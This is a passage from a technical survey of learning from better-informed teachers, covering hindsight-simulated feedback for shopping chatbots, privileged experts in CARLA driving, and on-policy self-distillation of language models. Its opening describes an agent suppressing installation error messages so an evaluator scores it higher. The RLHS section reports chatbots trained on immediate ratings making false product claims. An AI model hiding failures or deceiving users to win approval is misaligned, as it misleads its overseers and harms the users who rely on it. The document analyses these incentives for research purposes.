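In one example, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages. If the next installation fails, the log looks the same as if the agent had never attempted it.

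Suppose a failed installation is worth −1 and no attempt is worth 0. If the evaluator thinks an empty log has a 10% chance of hiding a failure, a visible failure scores −1 and a hidden failure scores −0.1. The agent gains 0.9 points by hiding the error, although the user's computer is in the same condition. An evaluator who assumed that every empty log hid a failure would remove this incentive, but would also penalise an agent that had sensibly stopped before attempting the installation.

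### Feedback after a simulated outcome

An evaluator who sees everything the model did may still misjudge it, because the evaluator often has to predict what will follow from the model's advice, and the model can influence that prediction. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who needs an 8K television may give the chatbot a high rating after hearing that one is in stock, then find out at home that the claim was false.

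Their method, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, delays the rating. A user talks to the chatbot and makes a choice, and a world model simulates the result. The evaluator then rates the conversation with the result in view. Liang and colleagues express the difference as two expected values of the user's utility $U$:

$$V_{\text{foresight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim b^H}[U],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}=\mathbb E_{s\sim P^W}[U]$$

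What the chatbot says affects the human belief $b^H$ but not the world model's distribution $P^W$, as long as the conversation is not an input to the world model. The chatbot can influence what the user buys, but not whether the simulated television has 8K resolution. Errors in the world model can still make the feedback wrong, but the chatbot cannot cause them by exaggerating.

During training, the larger Llama 3.1 70B served as the user, the evaluator and the world model. The chatbots were Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, which are small and old by 2026 standards. In each shopping task, the chatbot had full details of three products, and the user had to ask about them. True utility was 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying an unsuitable product. For a suitable product, it was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying 1,000 when a suitable product was available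 for 800 gave 0.8.

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while true utility fell below zero. With simulated outcomes, both rose. Liang and colleagues then tested two trained versions of Llama 3 8B with 200 people, half of whom used each version. The participants rated the chatbot before and after they learned whether their purchase met their needs, and buyers could return the product:

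| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot. The other differences are large and very unlikely to be due to chance.

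Training on shopping conversations also had some effect outside shopping. On TrustLLM, a set of trustworthiness tests, the average hallucination score (higher is better) was 0.44 for the original Llama 3 8B, 0.43 after training on immediate feedback and 0.50 after training on simulated outcomes. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, changed less, from 68.5% originally to 70.0% with immediate feedback and 66.7% with simulated outcomes.

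Simulating outcomes makes it possible to collect feedback without real users making bad purchases. Outcomes are easiest to simulate when a choice has one clear result, and Liang and colleagues acknowledge that consequences which unfold over many stages would need a more elaborate simulation. Participants who bought nothing received no new information before their second rating, so they could not learn that the chatbot had talked them out of a good purchase.

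## How over-informed experts affect driving safety

An expert program that reads a driving simulator's exact state can brake for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, or turn across traffic with half a second to spare. A student that learns to imitate this driving from sensor data may learn to stop for no visible reason and to accept gaps it cannot judge. *LEAD* (Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues, 2025) measured how much better a student drives when its expert has less of this information.

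### The expert, the student and the score

Nguyen and colleagues started with PDM-Lite, a handwritten expert for CARLA, the simulator that Chen and colleagues used in *Learning by cheating*. PDM-Lite works in three stages:

1. It plans a route on the simulator's road map, as a line of points 10 cm apart.
2. It bends this line around obstacles missing from the map, such as parked cars.
3. It chooses a speed based on the speed limit, the distance to other traffic and predicted collisions. To predict collisions, it uses the exact position and motion of every nearby road user.

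The researchers record the expert's drives along with readings from the car's simulated sensors. The student, TransFuser v5, learns by behaviour cloning to predict the expert's path and speed. Its inputs are a camera view, a laser scan and a single target point farther along the route.

CARLA's driving score mixes safety with progress. It is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty for each infraction: 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that finishes its route but hits one pedestrian and one vehicle scores 30, while a car that stops halfway without an infraction scores 50. Nguyen and colleagues used Bench2Drive, which has 220 routes of about 150 metres, and Longest6 v2, which has 36 routes of about 2 km.

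### Hazards the student cannot see

When the PDM-Lite expert brakes for someone outside the student's view, the recording shows a stop with no visible cause. Nguyen and colleagues call this visibility asymmetry. The expert's privileged information also removes useful caution from the recordings, because an expert with data showing that nobody is behind a parked van does not need to slow down as it passes.

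The revised expert, also called LEAD, ignores road users and traffic lights outside the camera view. Nguyen and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for LEAD* describes how it also slows down where the view is poor. At junctions, it calculates a visibility score for each camera:

$$s=\frac{q}{d_{\max}}\cdot\frac{|P_{\text{vis}}|}{|P|}$$

Here $P$ is the set of points in the camera's depth data, and $P_{\text{vis}}$ contains those that are at a relevant height and distance and belong to relevant kinds of object. The distance $q$ is a high quantile of these points' distances, and $d_{\max}$ scales it. If $q$ is 20 metres, $d_{\max}$ is 50 metres and half the points in $P$ are in $P_{\text{vis}}$, the score is 0.2. A low score makes the expert slow down before it enters the junction.

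The LEAD expert also slows down in rain, fog and darkness, and on narrow streets lined with parked cars. These reductions total at most 1.75 metres per second, so the expert can still reach 23.7 km/h in a 30 km/h zone.

The *LEAD* project page illustrates a side benefit of limiting the expert's view. The expert sometimes moves into an unsafe gap, as the student might, and then has to recover, so its recordings include some recoveries for the student to copy.

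### Safety margins that depend on exact speeds

Suppose an oncoming car is 40 metres away and travelling at 10 metres per second. It will arrive in 4 seconds, so an expert that needs 3.5 seconds to turn across its path has enough time. If a student makes the same turn because it thinks the car is travelling at 10 metres per second, but the actual speed is 12.5, the car will arrive after 3.2 seconds and hit the student. The expert's small margin is safe only with the expert's measurements. Nguyen and colleagues call this uncertainty asymmetry. In one of their examples, a student that had learned from such driving braked too late and hit a pedestrian in clear conditions.

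LEAD leaves more room for error. It stops for a moving pedestrian once enough of the pedestrian's pixels are visible, instead of waiting until it predicts a collision. It stops completely for an emergency vehicle that the sensors can detect. During turns across traffic, it doubles the length, width and height of other vehicles in its collision checks.

Retraining the same student on the same amount of LEAD data raised its score on Longest6 v2 from 22.5 to 34.1. Its Bench2Drive score rose by only 1.4 points. The researchers changed the expert's visibility and its safety margins together, so these results do not show how much each contributed.

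### Too little information about the route

The expert, PDM-Lite, follows a detailed route, while the student, TransFuser v5, gets one target point. This intent asymmetry differs from the other two because a real car's navigation system could supply more of the route. Nguyen and colleagues therefore changed the student instead of restricting the expert.

When the target point was in the next lane, the student steered sharply toward it regardless of traffic and obstacles. When the point was far away or behind the car, as can happen in a roundabout, the planned path sometimes became incoherent. Part of the cause was a small recurrent network at the end of the model, which used the target point to adjust the path but not the speed. A car that had left its route could therefore swerve back at an unsuitable speed.

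The new student, TransFuser v6, has no such network and processes the target point together with the scene. It also receives the previous and next target points. The table shows the average driving scores from three training runs, with each row adding one change to the row above:

| Change | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| TransFuser v5, trained on PDM-Lite | 22.5 ± 4.4 | 83.6 ± 0.3 |
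| Trained on LEAD instead | 34.1 ± 1.5 | 84.9 ± 0.5 |
| Target point processed with the scene | 40.7 ± 2.9 | 87.3 ± 0.5 |
| Three target points | 42.1 ± 0.8 | 89.3 ± 0.5 |

More than half of the gain on the longer routes came from changing the expert, and the last gain there was small compared with the variation between runs. Infractions per 100 km generally fell with each set of changes, but the car strayed from its route more often after the changes to the target points. Before those changes, it tended to steer straight at the target, which was dangerous but also brought it back on course.

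### The remaining gap to the expert

With more data, a larger image network and radar, TransFuser v6 scored 62 on Longest6 v2 and 95.2 on Bench2Drive. Better sensors account for part of these results. A version with a smaller network scored 43 on Longest6 v2 with cameras alone and 52 with a laser scanner added. A designer can therefore narrow the information gap between expert and student by giving the student more information as well as by giving the expert less.

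On Bench2Drive, the student completed 86.8% of routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. Its success rate rose from 58% to 98% in overtaking but stayed at 40% in giving way, despite the new rule for emergency vehicles.

The student did much worse in Town13, which was not in its training data and has routes averaging 12.4 km. Its distance-adjusted score was 4.0, compared with 2.1 for TransFuser v5 and 58.5 for PDM-Lite. Adding Town13 to the training data raised the score to 14.7, so unfamiliar surroundings explain only part of the shortfall. Nguyen and colleagues attribute much of the remaining gap between student and expert to the limits of behaviour cloning.

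### Why a better driver can be a worse teacher

An expert's driving score measures how well it drives with its own information. The LEAD and PDM-Lite experts both score 73 on Longest6 v2, and they score 96.8 and 97.0 on Bench2Drive, yet LEAD's student scores 11.5 points higher than PDM-Lite's on Longest6 v2. Narrowly avoiding a collision doesn't lower the expert's score, but a student that copies the manoeuvre with a small error may crash.

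Da Col, Igl and colleagues (2026), in *OPTED*, found a case in which the better expert produced the less safe student. They trained three teachers by reinforcement learning and distilled each into a student that received the same map and traffic data. Two of the teachers also had a memory, which the student lacked. In this comparison, the scene score is zero if the car causes a collision or leaves the road, and otherwise depends on progress. The other measure is the distance driven per infraction:

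| Teacher | Teacher's scene score | Teacher's km per infraction | Student's scene score | Student's km per infraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory, rewarded only for reaching goals | 97.4% | 2.66 | 96.6% | 1.75 |
| Memory, also rewarded for progress | 97.7% | 3.74 | 96.8% | 2.08 |
| No memory, also rewarded for progress | 93.3% | 3.17 | 93.0% | 2.86 |

The teacher in the middle row was better than the one below it on both measures, but its student drove 27% less distance per infraction. Da Col and colleagues attribute this partly to memory. A teacher that acts on what it remembers may choose different actions in situations that look identical to the student. The teachers' networks differed in other ways too, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of memory. The students of the two higher-scoring teachers had higher scene scores, so the students' ranking depends on how much weight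 progress gets.

Inconsistent speeds cause a similar problem. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that Think2Drive, an expert trained by reinforcement learning, drives at different speeds in scenes that look alike.

Limiting the expert's information does not always help by itself. In *RoG-DAgger*, Zhong, Sicking and colleagues (2026) restricted an expert to road users within the student's field of view. They also let it swerve as well as brake, and had it intervene when braking alone would no longer prevent a collision. This expert scored 55 on Longest6 v2, compared with 73 for PDM-Lite, but training with the full method raised the student's score from 22 to 45.

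Removing the field-of-view restriction lowered the student's rate of infraction-free routes on Bench2Drive by 2.9 percentage points, a smaller loss than from removing any other main part of the method. When Zhong and colleagues put the new expert into an existing method without changing the timing of its interventions, the student scored 86.8, compared with 87.6 with PDM-Lite. An expert's value as a teacher therefore depends on which situations it demonstrates as well as on what it can see.

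### Adjusting the teacher's influence by uncertainty

*When Does Adaptive Guidance Help?* (Haklidir, 2026) keeps the teacher's information fixed and varies how strongly the student follows it. The method, belief-aware distillation, trains a teacher that sees every vehicle and a student that sees an incomplete, noisy version of the scene. The student learns from reward and from a penalty for departing from the teacher's predicted action. The penalty's weight $\lambda_t$ depends on the student's estimated uncertainty.

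To estimate uncertainty, five small networks predict the student's next observation, and the algorithm measures their disagreement $u_t$. It then sets

$$\lambda_t=0.01+0.49\,\operatorname{clip}\!\left(\frac{u_t-u_{\text{lo}}}{u_{\text{hi}}-u_{\text{lo}}},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $u_{\text{lo}}$ and $u_{\text{hi}}$ are the 10th and 90th percentiles of disagreement during the first 800 training steps. The clip function keeps the fraction between 0 and 1. More disagreement therefore gives the teacher more influence.

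Haklidir tested the method in a simple highway simulator that hid each nearby vehicle at random with a probability of 10%, 25% or 50% per step. The table shows average returns, which combine speed, lane-keeping and collisions:

| Teacher's influence | 10% hidden | 25% hidden | 50% hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no memory | 136.6 | 81.9 | 75.2 |
| Fixed at 0.01 | 138.2 | 121.7 | 96.2 |
| Fixed at 0.1 | 114.2 | 117.0 | 105.6 |
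| Set by disagreement | 138.8 | 126.6 | 89.2 |
| Steady decline from 0.5 to 0.01 | – | – | 116.5 |

The adaptive method had the highest return in the two easier settings, but its lead over a fixed weight of 0.01 was small, and those results come from a single training run. With half the vehicles hidden, where each method had three runs, steadily lowering the weight did best. Even this ranking is uncertain, because two runs of the adaptive method with the same settings and random seed had returns of 98.8 and 134.0. The study does not show whether adaptive guidance prevents collisions, because Haklidir reports collision rates only for the fixed weight of 0.01. Those rates rose from 17.8% to 26.7% as more vehicles were hidden.

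The weight fell almost to its minimum within about 3,000 of the 50,000 steps, even when half the vehicles were hidden. Haklidir calls the cause "observability blindness". The networks predicted the student's observations, which recorded a hidden vehicle as zeros, and they could predict these zeros without knowing anything about the vehicle. Their agreement showed that they had learned the usual sensor readings, but there could still be a hidden vehicle on the road.

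The proposed remedy, which Haklidir has not tested, is to train the networks to predict the full state, including hidden vehicles. This may not be enough, because disagreement among the networks mostly reveals a lack of training data. If a pedestrian is behind a van half the time, five well-trained networks would all predict the same average, even though the van hides whether anyone is there. To detect missing information, the networks would also need to predict how widely the possible states vary.

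Even a better measure of uncertainty could have the wrong effect under Haklidir's rule, which strengthens imitation where the student is uncertain. If the student is uncertain because a pedestrian may be hidden from its view, stronger imitation pulls it toward an average of the teacher's two responses, braking and driving on. Weihs and colleagues' ADVISOR instead weakens imitation where the student cannot predict the teacher.

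### From simulators to roads

CARLA allows long drives in which mistakes have consequences, but its roads, pedestrians and accidents are artificial. LEAD's visibility rules depend on whether a pedestrian appears in the simulated image, but a real vision system can fail to recognise someone in plain view. The rules also needed tuning for CARLA, and Nguyen and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work with learned experts or human drivers. Scores can be hard to compare even within CARLA. Nguyen and colleagues list an earlier model, SimLingo, at 22 on Longest6 v2, while *CLEAR* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists it at 13.

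Nguyen and colleagues also trained a camera-only version of their model on real driving data, with and without added CARLA data. The CARLA data raised its score from 85.4 to 86.4 on NAVSIM v1, from 28.3 to 31.4 on NAVSIM v2, and from 7.51 to 7.76 on a Waymo benchmark. The CARLA data supplied only the simulator's labels for what was in each image, not the expert's driving, so these results show that simulated images can improve perception but not whether the expert's more cautious behaviour transfers to real roads.

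These benchmarks score short plans made from recorded scenes, so a high score does not guarantee that a model drives well. *DriveZero* (2026) reports a higher score than the human driver's on NAVSIM v1. But Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *LaWanle* that models with high NAVSIM scores often fail ordinary turns when they control the car continuously in realistic reconstructions of recorded drives. Six leading models completed only 36% of turns on average, and most failures did not involve another vehicle. Rotating the car by 4 degrees at the start of a junction caused the three models tested this way to fail between a fifth and a third of the turns they had completed without the rotation.

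Da Col and colleagues tested the camera-only LEAD model in similar reconstructions. It drove 0.23 km per infraction at first, and 0.43 km after a privileged teacher corrected it on its own simulated drives. The share of scenes in which the car caused a collision rose from 10% to 23%, partly because each test ends at the first failure, so a car that stays on the road longer has more time to hit something. Da Col and colleagues found about as many collisions per kilometre as before, so the improvement came mainly from staying on the road.

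## Language models taught by a better-informed copy of themselves

One language model can be both teacher and student, because extra text in its prompt changes what it predicts. The teacher's prompt contains information the student's lacks, such as the worked solution to a mathematics problem. As in DAgger, the student makes the attempts and the teacher labels them. This method, called on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), spread quickly in 2026 as an alternative or addition to reinforcement learning, which usually gives a model only one reward per attempt.

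### Reinforcement learning on whole answers

The usual comparison is with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program gives each a reward $R_i$ of 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if not. The advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\bar R}{s_R}$$

where $\bar R$ and $s_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update then raises or lowers the probability of every token (a word or part of a word) in the answer by reference to that one number.

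GRPO needs no critic, because the group's average reward serves as the baseline. But a wrong answer may contain twenty good steps and one bad one, and GRPO penalises every step equally. If every answer in the group is wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

### One round of self-distillation

*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) introduced OPSD for mathematics, with reference solutions as the privileged information. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, describe the procedure in detail:

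1. The student reads the problem $x$ and writes an answer $y$, which the original version limits to 1,024 tokens.
2. The teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads the problem, the reference solution $z$ and the student's answer. At each position, it gives a probability for every token that could come next. It writes nothing itself, so it can process all positions at once.
3. The program compares these probabilities with the student's own at the same positions.
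4. It updates the student to reduce the difference and returns to step 1 with new problems.

For an answer of $N$ tokens, the loss is the average forward KL divergence:

$$\mathcal L=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_T(\cdot\mid x,z,y_{<n})\,\big\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid x,y_{<n})\big)$$

Here $y_{<n}$ is the part of the student's answer before position $n$. The original version also caps how much any one token in the vocabulary can add to the loss.

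Suppose the student writes the two tokens "add both" where it should have multiplied, and only two tokens are possible at each position:

| Position | Student's probabilities | Teacher's probabilities | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "add" 0.70, "multiply" 0.30 | "add" 0.10, "multiply" 0.90 | 0.79 |
| 2 | "both" 0.90, "the" 0.10 | "both" 0.95, "the" 0.05 | 0.02 |

Without the cap, the loss is the average, 0.41. At each position, the update shifts a token's logit (the score from which the model computes the token's probability) in proportion to $\pi_T-\pi_S$. If the two logits at position 1 move by the full difference of 0.6 in opposite directions, the probability of "multiply" rises from 0.30 to 0.59. The probabilities at position 2 hardly change. GRPO would have given both tokens the same negative advantage.

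The detailed signal reduces the amount of text the model has to write. In the original experiments, GRPO used eight answers of up to 16,000 tokens per problem, while OPSD used one of up to 1,024. According to Robert and Qader, OPSD matched or exceeded GRPO's accuracy, but each update took longer, at 20.6 seconds against 11.2 in a comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model. They also advise caution about the scores. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 questions, the best checkpoint of a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 43.9% and the final one 41.1%, a difference of less than one question is worth.

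### Error messages and hidden reasoning

Hübotter and colleagues proposed a closely related method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), within days of OPSD. When the student writes a program, SDPO runs it, adds the resulting error message to the teacher's prompt, and has the teacher score the same program again. SDPO doesn't need a reference solution, but it does need an environment that gives informative feedback. Robert and Qader report that SDPO solved 48.8% of problems on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for GRPO.

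Companies often hide the reasoning of their strongest models, so outsiders can record which actions a model took but not why. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem with a method called π-Distill, which puts the recorded actions in the teacher's prompt and lets the teacher attempt the task. A smaller model may not be able to use these actions without training, so π-Distill trains the teacher as well as the student. The two share all their parameters and differ only in their prompts.

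The teacher's objective is to earn reward $R$ without straying far from what the student would do:

$$J_T=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}[R(y)]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

The student learns from the same attempts:

$$J_S=\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi_T}\left[\frac{\pi_S(y)}{\pi_T(y)}R(y)\right]-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)$$

The ratio corrects for sampling the attempt from the teacher rather than the student. Training maximises $\alpha J_T+(1-\alpha)J_S$, holding the other policy fixed in each term. The KL penalty in $J_T$ plays the same role as the reward penalty that Messikommer and colleagues used to make a robot's teacher easier to copy.

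| | OPSD | SDPO | π-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the attempts | Student | Student | Teacher |
| What only the teacher reads | A reference solution | Feedback on the attempt | A stronger model's actions, or hints based on them |
| Teacher's parameters | Frozen | Held close to the starting model or a running average of the student | Shared with the student and trained |
| Reward in the objective | No | No | Yes |

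Penaloza and colleagues tested π-Distill on travel planning and on simulated customer service for a shop. It outperformed the standard recipe of supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's attempts followed by reinforcement learning with a form of GRPO, even when that recipe had access to the stronger model's full reasoning. Their version of OPSD, which adds a reward and uses reverse KL, also beat the standard recipe in some cases. Training the teacher first and distilling it afterwards worked less well than training the teacher and student together.

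### The part of the teacher's prediction that the student cannot match

*Self-Distilled RLVR* (2026) identifies a limit on OPSD that more training cannot remove. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, of which GRPO is an example.) The limit is easiest to see in a formula from Feng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *PAST*. Let $h$ be the problem and the answer so far, $a$ the next token and $\bar\pi$ the teacher's probabilities averaged over the privileged information that could accompany $h$. The expected loss splits into two parts:

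$$\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T\,\|\,\pi_S)\big]=I(a;z\mid h)+\mathbb E\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar\pi\,\|\,\pi_S)\big]$$

The first part is the mutual information between the teacher's next token and the privileged information. It measures how much $z$ helps predict the teacher's choice once $h$ is known. It does not depend on the student, so training can reduce only the second part, which reaches zero when the student follows $\bar\pi$. Robots learn this same averaged policy from a teacher with hidden information. In the two-door example, the first part is the loss of 0.69 that remained.

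Adding a constant to the loss does no harm, since it does not change which student is best. *Self-Distilled RLVR* attributes the damage to individual updates. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) summarise the argument in *DemoPSD*. Each training example comes with one solution, so its gradient contains a deviation specific to that solution. The variance of this deviation is proportional to the mutual information. Early in training, the useful part of the gradient is larger than this deviation, and performance improves. As the student approaches the averaged policy, the useful part shrinks and the deviations dominate. The student then starts to associate particular problems with their solutions, which does not help with new problems.

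Experiments often, but not always, show this rise and fall. *CEPO* (2026) reports that both OPSD and SDPO ended below the untrained model on four of five benchmarks.

The answer to a well-posed mathematics problem can be derived from the problem itself, unlike the hazard's position in the two-door example, which the student cannot infer from what it sees. If the answer is the only extra information the teacher has, a student with unlimited computation could work it out and match the teacher exactly. A real student cannot do this within the computation available for one token. It needs many tokens of reasoning first, and a teacher that already has the answer may favor less reasoning. Even unlimited computation would not be enough if the problem does not determine the privileged information, as when there are several valid solutions and the teacher has read only one.

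### A perfect teacher that teaches nothing

Feng and colleagues prove that a teacher can succeed every time and still teach its student nothing. In their example, a string of $T$ zeros and ones is correct if all its digits are the same. The student picks each digit at random, so it succeeds with probability $2^{1-T}$, or 1 in 512 for ten digits.

The teacher's privileged information is the student's completed answer. At every position, the teacher predicts the last digit of that answer. If the student wrote 0110100101, the teacher predicts 1 at all ten positions, so its own answer would be 1111111111, which is correct.

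At the fourth position, after the student has written 011, the teacher predicts whatever the tenth digit turned out to be. That digit was random and independent of the first three, so over many attempts the teacher predicts 0 and 1 equally often, which matches the probabilities the student already has. The same is true at every other position, so the average update is zero. The loss stays at 0.69 per token, and all of it is mutual information.

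The student has all the information it needs for this task, since it could succeed every time by repeating its first digit. But the teacher's predictions never favour repetition, because the teacher scores attempts that the student has already made at random. If the student instead learned from answers that the teacher wrote, such as 0000000000 and 1111111111, it would see that each digit matches the one before. Training on the teacher's attempts, as π-Distill does, can therefore teach the student a pattern that it can't learn from having its own attempts scored. Poddar and colleagues' robots learned to keep acting on a guess in a similar way.

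Feng and colleagues also show that if the teacher's changes raise, on average, the student's chance of success when the student itself completes the answer, the averaged policy keeps that improvement. Their method, PAST, trains the teacher accordingly. On correct attempts, the teacher learns to agree with the student. On failed attempts, it learns by GRPO to find successful answers, with a penalty for those the student would be unlikely to write.

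With a 1.7-billion-parameter model, PAST averaged 48.4% on three mathematics competitions, compared with 42.8% for OPSD, 40.5% for GRPO and 38.6% before training. Showing the teacher the student's attempt without training the teacher improved OPSD's score by only 0.6 points, and training the teacher without showing it the attempt improved the score by 0.1. The benefit may be smaller for larger models, as PAST's advantage over OPSD was 0.8 points in a single run with a 4-billion-parameter model.

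### Measuring leakage

Leakage is easiest to recognise when a student mentions something that is not in its prompt. *Beyond Absolute Imitation* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a trained model cites a "reference solution" while solving a problem that came without one. Zhang counted such shortcuts at 21 points during training, and OPSD produced an average of 13 per count, with 23 at the end.

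The same words are harmless when the teacher writes them, because its prompt does contain the solution. Penaloza and colleagues found that leakage rose in their teacher's attempts but not in the student's at test time. Counting leakage only in training data could therefore overstate the problem in the deployed model.

Counting phrases does not detect when a student jumps to a conclusion without explanation. Zhang also measured how much probability the teacher gives to tokens that are improbable under the student. This share rose toward the end of an answer, particularly in answers of more than 1,024 tokens. One likely reason is that the student's reasoning has drifted from the reference solution by then, while the teacher still gives high probability to the solution's ending. But a high share can also mean that the teacher is correcting a real mistake, so it is at best a warning sign.

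Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, separated what a teacher can exploit from what a student can learn. They changed the household game ALFWorld so that finishing a task revealed a passcode, and only the passcode counted. They then compared several kinds of privileged information:

- With only the correct passcode in its prompt, the untrained model succeeded 98.1% of the time. Training a student on this information left it exactly where it started.
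- A full record of how to do the task, ending in the correct passcode, produced a much better student. Replacing the passcode with a false one made almost no difference to the student, although it changed the informed model's success rate by 25 points.
- A record of a different task, followed by the correct passcode, gave a student that succeeded 45.0% of the time, about half as often as one trained with the right record.

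Ranking privileged information by how much it helps the teacher would have put the useless passcode near the top. Zou and colleagues propose testing whether the information makes the teacher lower the probability of the student's mistakes more than that of comparable steps in other attempts. Across nine combinations of model and benchmark, this measure always correlated positively with the trained student's performance, with correlations from 0.10 to 0.94, while those for the teacher's improvement ranged from −0.56 to 0.96. The test needs a judge, in practice another model, to identify the mistakes.

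### Answers, solutions, hints and feedback

Robert and Qader propose a rule from robotics that privileged information helps a student that can reconstruct it at test time and harms one that has to presuppose it. By this rule, the bare answer is the riskiest thing to show a teacher, and the full solution is only slightly less risky. Plans, hints and feedback on errors should be safer. They warn that the evidence for this ranking is incomplete, and most of it comes from comparisons of a few kinds of information at a time.

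Two of these comparisons fit the rule. Kara and Ersoy used a critique that repeats the correct steps of the student's attempt word for word and rewrites only the wrong ones. Training with this critique scored 5.3 points higher than training with a reference solution and 16.1 points higher than GRPO. The critique changes the teacher's predictions mainly at the student's errors, whereas a reference solution changes them almost everywhere, even where the student was right. Yu and colleagues found that step-by-step hints raised a score from 63.0 to 71.3, while giving the final answer instead lowered it to 59.5. But their teacher was also a stronger model than the student, so the result may not carry over to self-distillation.

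More recent experiments give reason to doubt how much of the benefit comes from the privileged information. In *What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?*, Zhang, Chow and colleagues (2026) wrote six versions of the reference for each of 5,319 mathematics problems, keeping the final answer the same across all six. They also trained a student whose teacher had no reference. That teacher still differed from the student because it scored answers in "thinking" mode, in which the model reasons at length before it answers, while the student wrote its training answers directly. Many OPSD experiments use this arrangement.

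The untrained 1.7-billion-parameter model solved about 80% of the test problems in thinking mode. Training for 100 steps changed this as follows:

| What the teacher read | Average length in tokens | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No reference | 0 | 1.80 |
| The answer to a different problem | 13 | 1.67 |
| Answer only | 13 | 2.41 |
| Central idea | 76 | 2.15 |
| Key steps | 284 | 2.80 |
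| Polished solution | 526 | 3.10 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 841 | 2.54 |
| Complete reasoning | 4,916 | 2.38 |

Training without a reference produced more than half of even the largest gain. The polished solution added another 1.3 points (95% interval 0.2 to 2.4), but this advantage was not statistically significant after correcting for the six versions tested. In a second model, complete reasoning added 2.0 points after 50 steps, but by step 100 every version of that model performed worse than before training.

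The student's own answers mattered more than the choice of reference. When the student wrote its training answers in thinking mode, training lowered performance instead of improving it with all three references tested. These answers were also longer, so the training loss covered only their opening, and the experiment does not show whether thinking mode or this partial coverage was responsible. Robert and Qader report a similar problem from other work, in which OPSD lowered the scores of thinking models by up to 17%. One proposed cause is that an informed teacher discourages the student from expressing doubt.

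Tian, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Should a Self-Teacher See?*, compared a full solution with much vaguer descriptions. These are average scores on three mathematics competitions, using the best checkpoint for each:

| What the teacher read | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.9 | 60.3 | 62.1 |
| Full solution | 43.9 | 63.4 | 66.7 |
| Name of a suitable method | 40.8 | 64.1 | 68.2 |
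| General way to view the problem | 42.8 | 64.8 | 66.9 |
| Category of problem | 43.6 | 64.6 | 67.2 |
| Answer only | 42.1 | 63.6 | 66.8 |

The category is a label averaging about 18 tokens that a capable student could usually supply itself. It did as well as a 657-token solution in the smallest model and slightly better in the other two, by 1.0 point in the 4B model and 0.5 in the 8B model over three training runs. This result fits both the rule that information the student can reconstruct is safer and the finding that OPSD needs little privileged information in mathematics. Tian and colleagues trained no student without a reference, so their scores cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

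The details of the privileged information matter more in tasks that involve many actions. Zou and colleagues tested 16 kinds of privileged information on household tasks, everyday jobs that require writing code for simulated apps, and customer service. Complete records of a successful attempt generally produced better students than summaries, checklists or advice. Including what the environment returned after each action usually helped the two models without a thinking mode. Changing the model that wrote the hints changed results on ALFWorld by up to 36 points.

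Choudhury and Sodhi found that details hidden from the student could ruin its performance on ALFWorld, but their student learned by copying text that the teacher wrote. In OPSD, the teacher only scores text that the student wrote. It can still give a lucky guess a high score, but it cannot add a paragraph that depends on one.

Zou and colleagues also combined OPSD with GRPO by adding their advantages for each token. With complete records and 99% of the weight on GRPO, the combination had a success rate of 95.1% on ALFWorld, compared with 85.0% for GRPO alone. The rates were 55.0% and 48.3% in customer service, and 43.9% and 42.9% on the app tasks. The 99% weight overstates GRPO's influence if GRPO's advantages are smaller than OPSD's. Most of the benefit came early. On ALFWorld, students trained with privileged information stopped improving after one pass through the training tasks, while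 students trained with GRPO alone continued to improve. Zou and colleagues recommend reducing the teacher's weight once improvement stops.

### Anchored residual guidance

Zhang's remedy for leakage is to use two teachers. The partial teacher reads the first half of the reference solution, without the final answer, and the full teacher reads all of it. The student's target $q$ starts from the partial teacher's probabilities and moves some of the way toward the full teacher's:

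$$\log q=\log q_{\text{part}}+\lambda\,(\log q_{\text{full}}-\log q_{\text{part}})-C$$

The constant $C$ makes the probabilities sum to one. With $\lambda=0$ the student copies the partial teacher, and with $\lambda=1$ it copies the full one. Suppose the next token is a number, and the partial teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.30 because the reasoning so far does not establish it. The full teacher, whose input includes the answer, gives it 0.90. With $\lambda=0.6$ and only two possible tokens, the target is 0.73. Where the second half of the solution does not change the prediction, the two teachers agree and the target equals their shared prediction.

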